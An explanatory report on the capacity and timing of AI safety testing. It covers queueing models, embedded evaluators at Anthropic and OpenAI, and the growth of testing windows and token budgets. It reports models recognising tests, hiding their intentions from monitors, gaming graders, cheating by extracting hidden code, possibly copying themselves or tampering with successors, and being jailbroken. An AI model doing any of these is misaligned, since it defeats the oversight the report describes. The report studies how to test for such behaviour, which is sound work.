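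Some of the cost comes before anyone runs a test. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean letting the model probe other people's systems.

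### Shared access for outside testers

Outside testers may have the staff and software for a thorough evaluation but too little access or time to run it. In July 2026, Axios reported that they often share a single access point to the model, with capped usage, and that some now get days for testing when they used to get weeks.

Suppose an evaluation needs 500 million tokens and the access point can handle 100 million a day. One group of testers with the access point to itself would finish in five days. If four groups each ran an evaluation of this size and shared the access point equally, each would need 20 days, and neither more testers nor quicker grading would shorten that.

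Cutting the number of trials would shorten testing. If optstop removed 81 per cent of the tokens, each of the four groups could finish in about four days. The developer could also raise the cap. It is already expected under the EU code to provide both its own and outside evaluators with enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

Outsiders can run a version of Deployment Simulation without the developer's private data. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. That is useful for a rough comparison but too weak to support a release decision by itself. Outsiders would also still need access to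 the unreleased model.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Better software helps testers make the most of the access they get, but it doesn't enable them to insist on more.

### Results that people must read

Automated tests produce transcripts and scores that somebody has to interpret. If only a few people can do that, the queue moves to them.

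Suppose the half-automated evaluation still takes 440 hours of the team's time, but 200 of those hours go to judging results, which only three of the 15 testers are qualified to do. Those three have 120 hours a week between them, so each candidate keeps them busy for 1.67 weeks and their utilisation is 83 per cent. Reviewing a candidate takes ten weeks on average, most of it spent waiting. The other twelve testers finish their 240 hours in 0.7 weeks. If review comes after their work, the average candidate takes 10.7 weeks, compared with 1.2 weeks if any tester could do any of the work. If the software produces a fifth more material to read, the three reviewers reach full utilisation and their backlog grows without limit.

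The usual answer is to automate some of the reading as well. Deployment Simulation uses AI graders to label the replies, because 1.3 million conversations are too many for people to read. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. If tools like these halved the reviewers' work, to 100 hours per candidate, review would take 1.4 weeks instead of ten.

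Graders make mistakes, however, and those that look for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning to determine what it intended. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Reviewers would then have to read a larger share of the transcripts themselves, while the tests produced more transcripts. A developer that automates its tests should therefore expect to train more reviewers, and the testers whose work was automated are the obvious candidates.

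### Models that recognise tests

Faster tests do nothing to stop models from deceiving their testers, and standardised tests may even be easier for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, and it correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests. These were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

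Recognising a test also seems to affect what models reason about. GPT-5.2 reasoned about who was overseeing it in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

Supporters of Deployment Simulation can reasonably reply that its conversations come from real users. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones. But this solves the problem only for behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. Few users ask for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, so testers still have to write those scenarios, and making each one convincing takes the expert hours that automation was supposed to save.

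## The case for testing throughout development

Even a faster safety test can come too late if it is run just before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such a test misses harm that a model can do while only its developer has access to it.

METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even while its developer only stores it or uses it internally. This makes it different from a car, a toy or a medical device, which mainly endangers its buyer and can sensibly be checked just before sale. Thieves could steal the model's weights and misuse them. Employees could misuse the model for their own ends. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and this could happen even during training. METR compares AI developers to researchers who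 study dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work.

The risk of theft is a stronger reason for better security than for more testing. An early test can still show how well the weights need protecting, which the developer needs to know early because withdrawing a model from use doesn't stop someone from stealing it. The other two risks are a stronger reason to test early, because a bad result could lead the developer to restrict or cancel internal use.

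METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast what their next models could do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle. They would still run the final test before release, which METR called "likely a necessary measure". The proposal therefore adds work for testers as well as moving some of it earlier.

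### What a finished model can't reveal

Apollo Research is an evaluator that specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It took up METR's argument in September 2026, after several security incidents during development. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught these incidents. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before release. Much also depends on company procedures that even a perfect test of the model would not examine, such as whether monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning.

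Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to show before it continues:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

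Red-teamers can look for such a tendency in a finished model, but finding out what training rewarded, or what the model did inside the company, requires examining training data and internal logs. Apollo therefore calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-level access.

### What Anthropic has agreed to

Outsiders were already testing unfinished models in 2024. Between March and June of that year, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers successive snapshots of GPT-4o. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The agreements of autumn 2026 also let outsiders see some of the company's internal records.

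Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. Under the previous terms, Anthropic could do both. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal risk report and needed its consent to publish, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

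Closer access has already led to a disagreement between evaluators and a developer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

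The public can't check most of the evidence behind such judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still describe what was missing and publish its main conclusions. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White's reply for Anthropic, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

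### What OpenAI has agreed to

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each has its own subject and limits on access.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

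METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

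Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce may publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released, even though the reason for testing early is the harm a model can do before release. This limit excludes at least one of the models, which is for internal use only.

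Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. It also falls short of the conditions that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out that month in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees" and to publish findings and evidence, with redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A ban on publishing anything about internal models is hard to reconcile with that.

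OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, it relies mainly on keeping models in isolated computing environments. For staff use it adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and for release it adds protection against misuse by the public. These reviews don't give outsiders access, which still depends on separate agreements with assessors.

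### Moving work out of the testing window

In queue terms, testing during development moves part of the service time to a date before the final candidate exists. Take the 600-hour team again, with a new model every two weeks and 800 hours of testing for each. Suppose that the team can do 500 of those hours on an earlier checkpoint and that all the results stay valid. The final candidate then needs only 300 hours, or half a week. If the testers put other work aside whenever a final candidate arrives, its average time in system is

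W = 0.5/(1 − 0.25) = 0.67 weeks,

compared with four weeks when all the testing comes at the end. The team still does 800 hours of work per model, so its utilisation remains 67 per cent.

Testers have to fit work on earlier checkpoints around the final candidates, and this work takes three weeks on average. The developer therefore has to supply a checkpoint well over three weeks before the final candidate is ready. Giving final candidates priority shortens their turnaround, which would average 1.9 weeks if testers took everything in order of submission.

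Now suppose that only half of the early results stay valid. The testers have to repeat 250 hours of work on the final candidate, which then needs 550 hours. With the 500 hours already spent, the model takes 1,050 hours in all. More generally, if a share v of the early work stays valid,

total hours per model = 800 + 500(1 − v).

In the table, final candidates have priority over early checkpoints. The calculations use TU Eindhoven's formulas for priority queues and treat the two groups as independent streams of random arrivals with exponentially distributed test lengths.

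| Early hours still valid | Hours on final candidate | Total hours per model | Utilisation | Average weeks, final candidate | Average weeks, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early testing | 800 | 800 | 67% | 4.0 | none |
| 500 | 300 | 800 | 67% | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 900 | 75% | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 250 | 550 | 1,050 | 88% | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| 0 | 800 | 1,300 | 108% | 4.0 | no limit |

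When half the early work stays valid, a final candidate still appears to take only 1.7 weeks, but the early tests now take almost 13. If the final candidate is ready eight weeks after the checkpoint, the team will often not have finished the early tests, and the remaining hours move back into the testing window. A manager who tracked only final candidates would not anticipate this. If the testers worked in order of submission, the delay would be obvious, because final candidates would average 7.1 weeks, longer than with no early testing.

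Each additional checkpoint adds to the load. Suppose the team tests two early checkpoints, and half the results from the 500 hours of testing expire each time the model changes. Testing takes 500 hours for the first checkpoint, 250 for the second and 550 for the final candidate. The total is 1,300 hours, more than the 1,200 at which the backlog starts to grow without limit.

Testing whenever something important changes could add many evaluations to a red team's queue. AISI suggests testing when a model beats the previous best results during training, when a developer adds a significant feature after release, and when outside research makes new abilities possible. These are all reasonable times to test, but a team near capacity would have to decide which justify a full evaluation and which need only automated tests.

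### When early testing saves work

Early testing can reduce the total load by making retests shorter, but only if its results remain valid after a fix. When a quarter of tests found a fault and every fix led to another full test, each model took 1,067 hours on average and spent 16 weeks in the system. If the 500 early hours still count, testers repeat only the other 300 after each fix. The average falls to 500 + 300/0.75 = 900 hours per model, and a final candidate takes one week from first submission to approval.

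When testing isn't tied to releases, evaluators can also choose when to test. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed all four developers in a single window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A team that scheduled its evaluations at regular intervals would shorten its queue, much as regular releases do.

### Late training can change the model

How much early testing stays valid depends on how much the model changes afterwards, and late training can change behaviour considerably. Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI found models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. Models may also get better at detecting tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test-awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement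 learning. These were different models, so the figures don't measure how fast any one model changes, but they are still a good reason to repeat deception tests on the final candidate.

Other results should stay valid for longer. If an early checkpoint can already help someone break into a computer network, the final model probably can too, and the developer can start building safeguards immediately. If the checkpoint can't help, that is much weaker evidence that the model still won't be able to after several more weeks of training. Testers can therefore reuse evidence of danger with more confidence than evidence of safety, but a release decision usually depends on evidence of safety.

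The time testers spend designing tasks and learning the developer's systems also remains useful when the weights change. If the team spent most of the 500 early hours on this preparation, it could expect to be near the top of the table. If it spent most of them measuring the model's honesty, assuming that half the hours remain useful might be optimistic.

Unlike outsiders who receive two checkpoints a month apart, embedded evaluators can see what training took place in between. This helps them choose which tests to repeat, though they might still choose wrongly.

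### Embedded evaluators are scarce too

METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours on one subject at one company. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take roughly 4,000 hours if all six people work full time, about as much as the 15-person team in the example supplies in seven weeks.

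Suppose that team assigned six of its testers to follow training. The other nine would supply 360 hours a week, but final candidates need 400, so the backlog would grow without limit. To keep the four-week average, the team would have to cut the final evaluation by 320 hours, from 800 to 480. The six embedded testers work 480 hours in the two weeks between candidates, so two-thirds of their work would have to replace final testing. Much of what embedded evaluators examine, such as monitoring and staff procedures, was never part of the final test, so a developer should probably plan to hire more people instead of counting on that reduction.

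In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is "not sufficiently staffed" for the job. He also objects that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives the evaluators. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. More funding could solve the staffing problem, but giving evaluators a right to stay would probably take a law.

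Developers could make better use of the few specialists by sharing them. Apollo Research argues that companies have little commercial reason to build their own expertise on scheming, so an outside group could develop it once and apply it at several developers. But this works only if such assessments become normal practice, and developers would then compete for the same specialists' time.

### Turning access into evidence

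*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises a different objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

METR's work at Anthropic supports them. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Seeing more of the company's records did not settle the matter, even for people who had spent eleven weeks there.

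Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or refute them. If a company claims that training never rewarded its model for evading oversight, evaluators know which training records to examine, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. A company could address this by deciding in advance what to do if a claim fails. For example, it could withhold the model from its own staff until engineers fix the fault and evaluators recheck the claim.

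## How long models have been tested, and what more time finds

The best response to a shortage of testing time depends partly on how much more testers find when they have longer. Developers rarely publish how long their tests last, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, outside evaluators and remarks in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

### Testing windows since GPT-4

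The best-known comparison of testing times comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025). It relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers reportedly had up to six months with GPT-4 and found dangerous capabilities only after two months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* put the likely testing time for o3 at less than a week.

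METR's reports are the main source for outside evaluators' work with OpenAI, and a copy on Longterm Wiki gives METR's testing window for GPT-4.5. Charnock and colleagues collected the figures for Anthropic's models from system cards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* covers a more recent case.

| Model and release | Testers | Time before release | Kind of source |
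|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not specified | Up to six months | Anonymous insider, in the press |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | About ten days | Evaluator |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Evaluator |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days | Anonymous insiders, in the press |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | System card |
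| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week | System card |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI, on cyber safeguards | Just over two days when it reported | System card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | Press |

Without GPT-4, the table is weak evidence of a decline. METR had ten days in 2024 and a week in early 2025, and later that year Anthropic's outside evaluators had about a week. The fall from months to days depends on a figure from one anonymous source, and it compares different kinds of work. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, using what its testers found, so those months included fixing the model. A week of outside access to a nearly finished model is only one part of a developer's testing.

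Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days instead of weeks to test models. They did not give their names or say which models they meant, so nobody can check the claim against a system card.

AISI's exclusion from early testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a clearer change, because Anthropic had said a year earlier that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. METR still tested the model before release, and Anthropic included METR's findings in the system card.

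Some testing periods have grown longer. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that more access than usual had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation" of GPT-5 in August 2025 (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations of particular models or groups of models in 2025 and two in 2026, alongside two exercises that each lasted a month or more. The list omits shorter assessments that METR wrote for other companies' system cards. Even so, METR seems to have moved some of its effort from quick checks before a release to longer studies of a developer.

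A single model can also have both a long and a short testing window. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o from March to June 2024, but it reportedly left its own safety team only a few days for tests before the May launch and sent out invitations to the launch party before those tests had begun. A critic could therefore accurately cite a few days of testing, and a defender four months.

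Red-team hours are even harder to find than dates. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and says it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and a single one would need about 80 years to do that much work.) This is good evidence that a lot of testing can fit into a short period. But GPU hours can't be converted into red-team hours, because an automated search repeats and varies attacks, while a skilled tester also decides what is worth attacking.

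### What evaluators could not finish

For a release decision, an evaluator often needs an upper bound on the model's ability, a level it almost certainly does not exceed. A low score isn't enough to set that bound if the testers might have got a higher one with another week's work.

METR had little time to test o1-preview. The model did no better on its tests than existing public models, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities. A little work on the agent scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, had improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR again had "a relatively short time" with o3, tried only simple scaffolds, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

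Evaluators may need better tests as well as more days. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But its tasks were too easy to establish an upper bound, and it wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". An extra week of running the same 38 tasks would not have helped much, because the evaluators needed that time earlier to write harder tasks.

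Within a few hours of testing Fable 5, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. With about two more days, they extended it to tasks in which the model acts over several steps, though it worked only some of the time. They had not yet gotten the model to complete a long attack reliably. AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and the work was still going on when Anthropic released the model.

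Readers might think the safeguards were weak if they saw only the first few hours of results, or that they had held if they saw only the last line. AISI warned against measuring the safeguards' strength by the time taken, because its testers had spent part of that time adapting their methods to longer tasks.

Cheating, rather than a lack of time, was the main obstacle when METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon, which METR normally reports for a model, is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer, that METR could not produce a figure it trusted. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out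 the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. More attempts would narrow that interval only if the model solved some of the long tasks without cheating.

METR wrote that it was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" whether a model had learned to evade its developer's monitors. The reason was much the same as the one Apollo Research gave for embedding evaluators.

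Safeguards can also limit testing. After Fable 5 came out, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it. The model refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days (*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*). More time would not have solved these problems without different terms of access.

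### Letting each attempt run longer

Testers can have weeks with a model and still underestimate it if they stop each attempt too soon. They usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. The limit did little harm when agents soon got stuck anyway.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and the security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more than older ones, so an evaluator who keeps the same budget from year to year will miss more each time.

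An attempt at AISI's token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. A thorough evaluation costs much more because it covers more subjects and people have to check the results.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks. Each model made ten attempts at every task on the five benchmarks, and in half of them it learned whether each answer it submitted was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work when its memory filled up. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to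 the one used in the study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
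| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more adds over eight points. HealthBench is the best evidence that more computing doesn't always help, because the budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect. The two software benchmarks had little left to gain because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI reports a much bigger gain on these benchmarks from a lower starting budget, with a rise of about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

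On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. In July 2026, AISI converted the results into a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models at that date, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60 per cent faster.

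AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and no model AISI had tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may matter most for safety.

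How far this applies to other dangers depends on whether the model gets feedback on its success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker's agent usually gets that feedback from the attack itself, which either opens the system or fails. Someone using a model's advice to grow a pathogen may wait weeks for a result. McFadyen and colleagues' findings are therefore a good reason to lengthen cyber tests but a weaker reason to lengthen biology tests, where the limiting factor is more often the availability of an expert who can judge the answer.

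Some evidence also supports Anna Wang's concern about faults that appear only in long tasks. OpenAI found unwanted behaviour during limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and warned that tests built for models that do shorter tasks may not detect it.

### A curve for finding flaws

The chance of finding a flaw rises with testing time, and a simple curve gives a rough idea of how quickly. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the average number of red-team hours needed to find a particular flaw. Suppose each hour has the same chance of success, 1/τ, however many hours have gone before. The chance of missing the flaw for t hours in a row is then (1 − 1/τ)^t, which is very close to exp(−t/τ) when τ is large. The chance of finding it is therefore

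P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ).

If a flaw takes an average of 500 hours to find (τ = 500 hours), testers have a 62 per cent chance of finding it in 480 hours, 70 per cent in 600 and 80 per cent in 800. The earlier examples, in which testers had an even chance of finding a flaw in any 300 hours, used the same curve with a τ of about 433 hours.

For the 600-hour team with random arrivals, raising each evaluation from 480 hours to 800 increases the chance of finding the flaw by 18 percentage points and the average time in system from 1.3 weeks to 4. A further increase to 1,080 hours adds only 9 more points, but the average time rises to 18 weeks because the team is near full capacity.

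This argument depends heavily on τ, the average time needed to find a flaw, and there is little data on it. The GPT-4 report contains one observation, a discovery after two months. If τ were two months for a flaw of that kind, a one-week test with the same staff would find it about 11 per cent of the time. One anonymous account can't establish an average, but it shows how often a short test could miss such a flaw.

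The best evidence that τ changes comes from AISI's jailbreak testing. According to the UK government, the time its red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Suppose the average rose from 10 minutes to 400. A one-hour test would almost always have found a jailbreak in the older model, but would find one in the newer model only 14 per cent of the time. Better safeguards caused the longer time, so the newer model is safer. But a developer that kept its one-hour test would overestimate the improvement, because most of its tests would now find no jailbreak.

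### Why discovery is lumpier than the curve

Real testers' chance of success varies from hour to hour. They may find almost nothing in the first week, while they learn the developer's tools and build a scaffold. Some flaws appear only after a series of smaller discoveries, as when AISI's testers first found a jailbreak for single questions and then had to make it work over several steps. Many flaws turn up in an afternoon, but a few take months to find.

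The table compares four cases in which the average time to discovery is 500 hours. In the second column, the chance of discovery is the same every hour. In the third, testers prepare for 200 hours and then need 300 more on average. In the fourth, they must make two discoveries, one after the other, each taking 250 hours on average. In the last, nine in ten flaws take 100 hours on average to find, and the rest take 4,100 on average.

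| Hours of testing | Constant chance | Preparation first | Two discoveries needed | Mostly easy flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0% | 6% | 57% |
| 480 | 62% | 61% | 57% | 90% |
| 600 | 70% | 74% | 69% | 91% |
| 800 | 80% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| 1,200 | 91% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

If testers need to prepare, or to make one discovery before another, very short tests do worse than the simple curve predicts and extending them helps more. Increasing the test from 480 hours to 800 adds 25 or 26 percentage points in these cases, compared with 18 on the simple curve. This supports giving outside evaluators their tools and documents before the window opens, so that preparation doesn't use up testing time.

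With mostly easy flaws, the same increase adds less than two points. This shows that 480 hours is enough for the easy flaws, but an average over all flaws is a poor measure of progress on the very hard ones. Those make up nearly all the flaws still undiscovered after 480 hours, and testers would need thousands of hours to have a good chance of finding them.

AISI's results on hacking tasks look like the product of such a mixture, with difficulties spread over a wide range. Suppose a third of flaws take 50 hours to find on average, a third take 500 and a third take 5,000. Testers would find 36 per cent of them in 100 hours, 45 per cent in 200, 54 per cent in 400, 65 per cent in 800 and 74 per cent in 1,600. Each doubling adds about ten points, much as each doubling of the token budget did for AISI. The similarity is suggestive, but AISI measured a model solving tasks, not people finding flaws.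 If red-teaming works the same way, testers will keep finding flaws for as long as they look, with no natural stopping point.

Discoveries can also come in clusters. After weeks in which nothing worked, one new trick may break a dozen safeguards in a morning. More attempts do not always mean proportionally more searching. By 5 June 2026, a public competition to break safeguards like those on Fable 5 had received about 100,000 attempts. Many of these were probably variations on the same few ideas, so counting them as independent would greatly exaggerate how thoroughly people had searched.

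Some flaws may be impossible to find with a given method. If testers cannot see three flaws in ten because the model recognises the test, or because they lack access to its internal records, the share they find levels off at 70 per cent however long they work. The developer would then do better to spend the next hundred hours on a different method.

### Drug reviewers and patent examiners

No developer has randomly assigned some models to short tests and others to long ones and then compared how the models turned out. Researchers have found some evidence that other kinds of reviewers who work to deadlines let more problems through when they hurry.

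The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks just before these deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

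| Later problem | Odds ratio, approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, and a handful of cases can change the result.

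That made errors in the data important. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, of the FDA, replied in the same journal that Carpenter's group had recorded some drugs wrongly, and that the corrected data did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues published corrections but maintained that the pattern held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the pattern again and suggests that deadlines may cause it by cutting short the FDA's discussions at the end of a review.

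Other researchers measured the speed of the whole review and disagreed about its effects. In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), Olson found more serious side effects among drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Grabowski and Wang found no significant link in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008).

The drugs approved just before a deadline may have been harder cases, which is a serious objection but doesn't fully explain the result. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one takes all the time available and would be more likely to cause trouble later however carefully they examined it. But drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as doubtful, and Carpenter and colleagues included those in the group that did better.

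The comparison with AI is also limited because FDA reviewers spend months on evidence from clinical trials that the company has already finished, whereas red-teamers have to produce most of their evidence during the testing window. If a deadline can harm decisions when the evidence is already available, it could plausibly do more harm when testers are still gathering it, though the drug studies can't show how much more.

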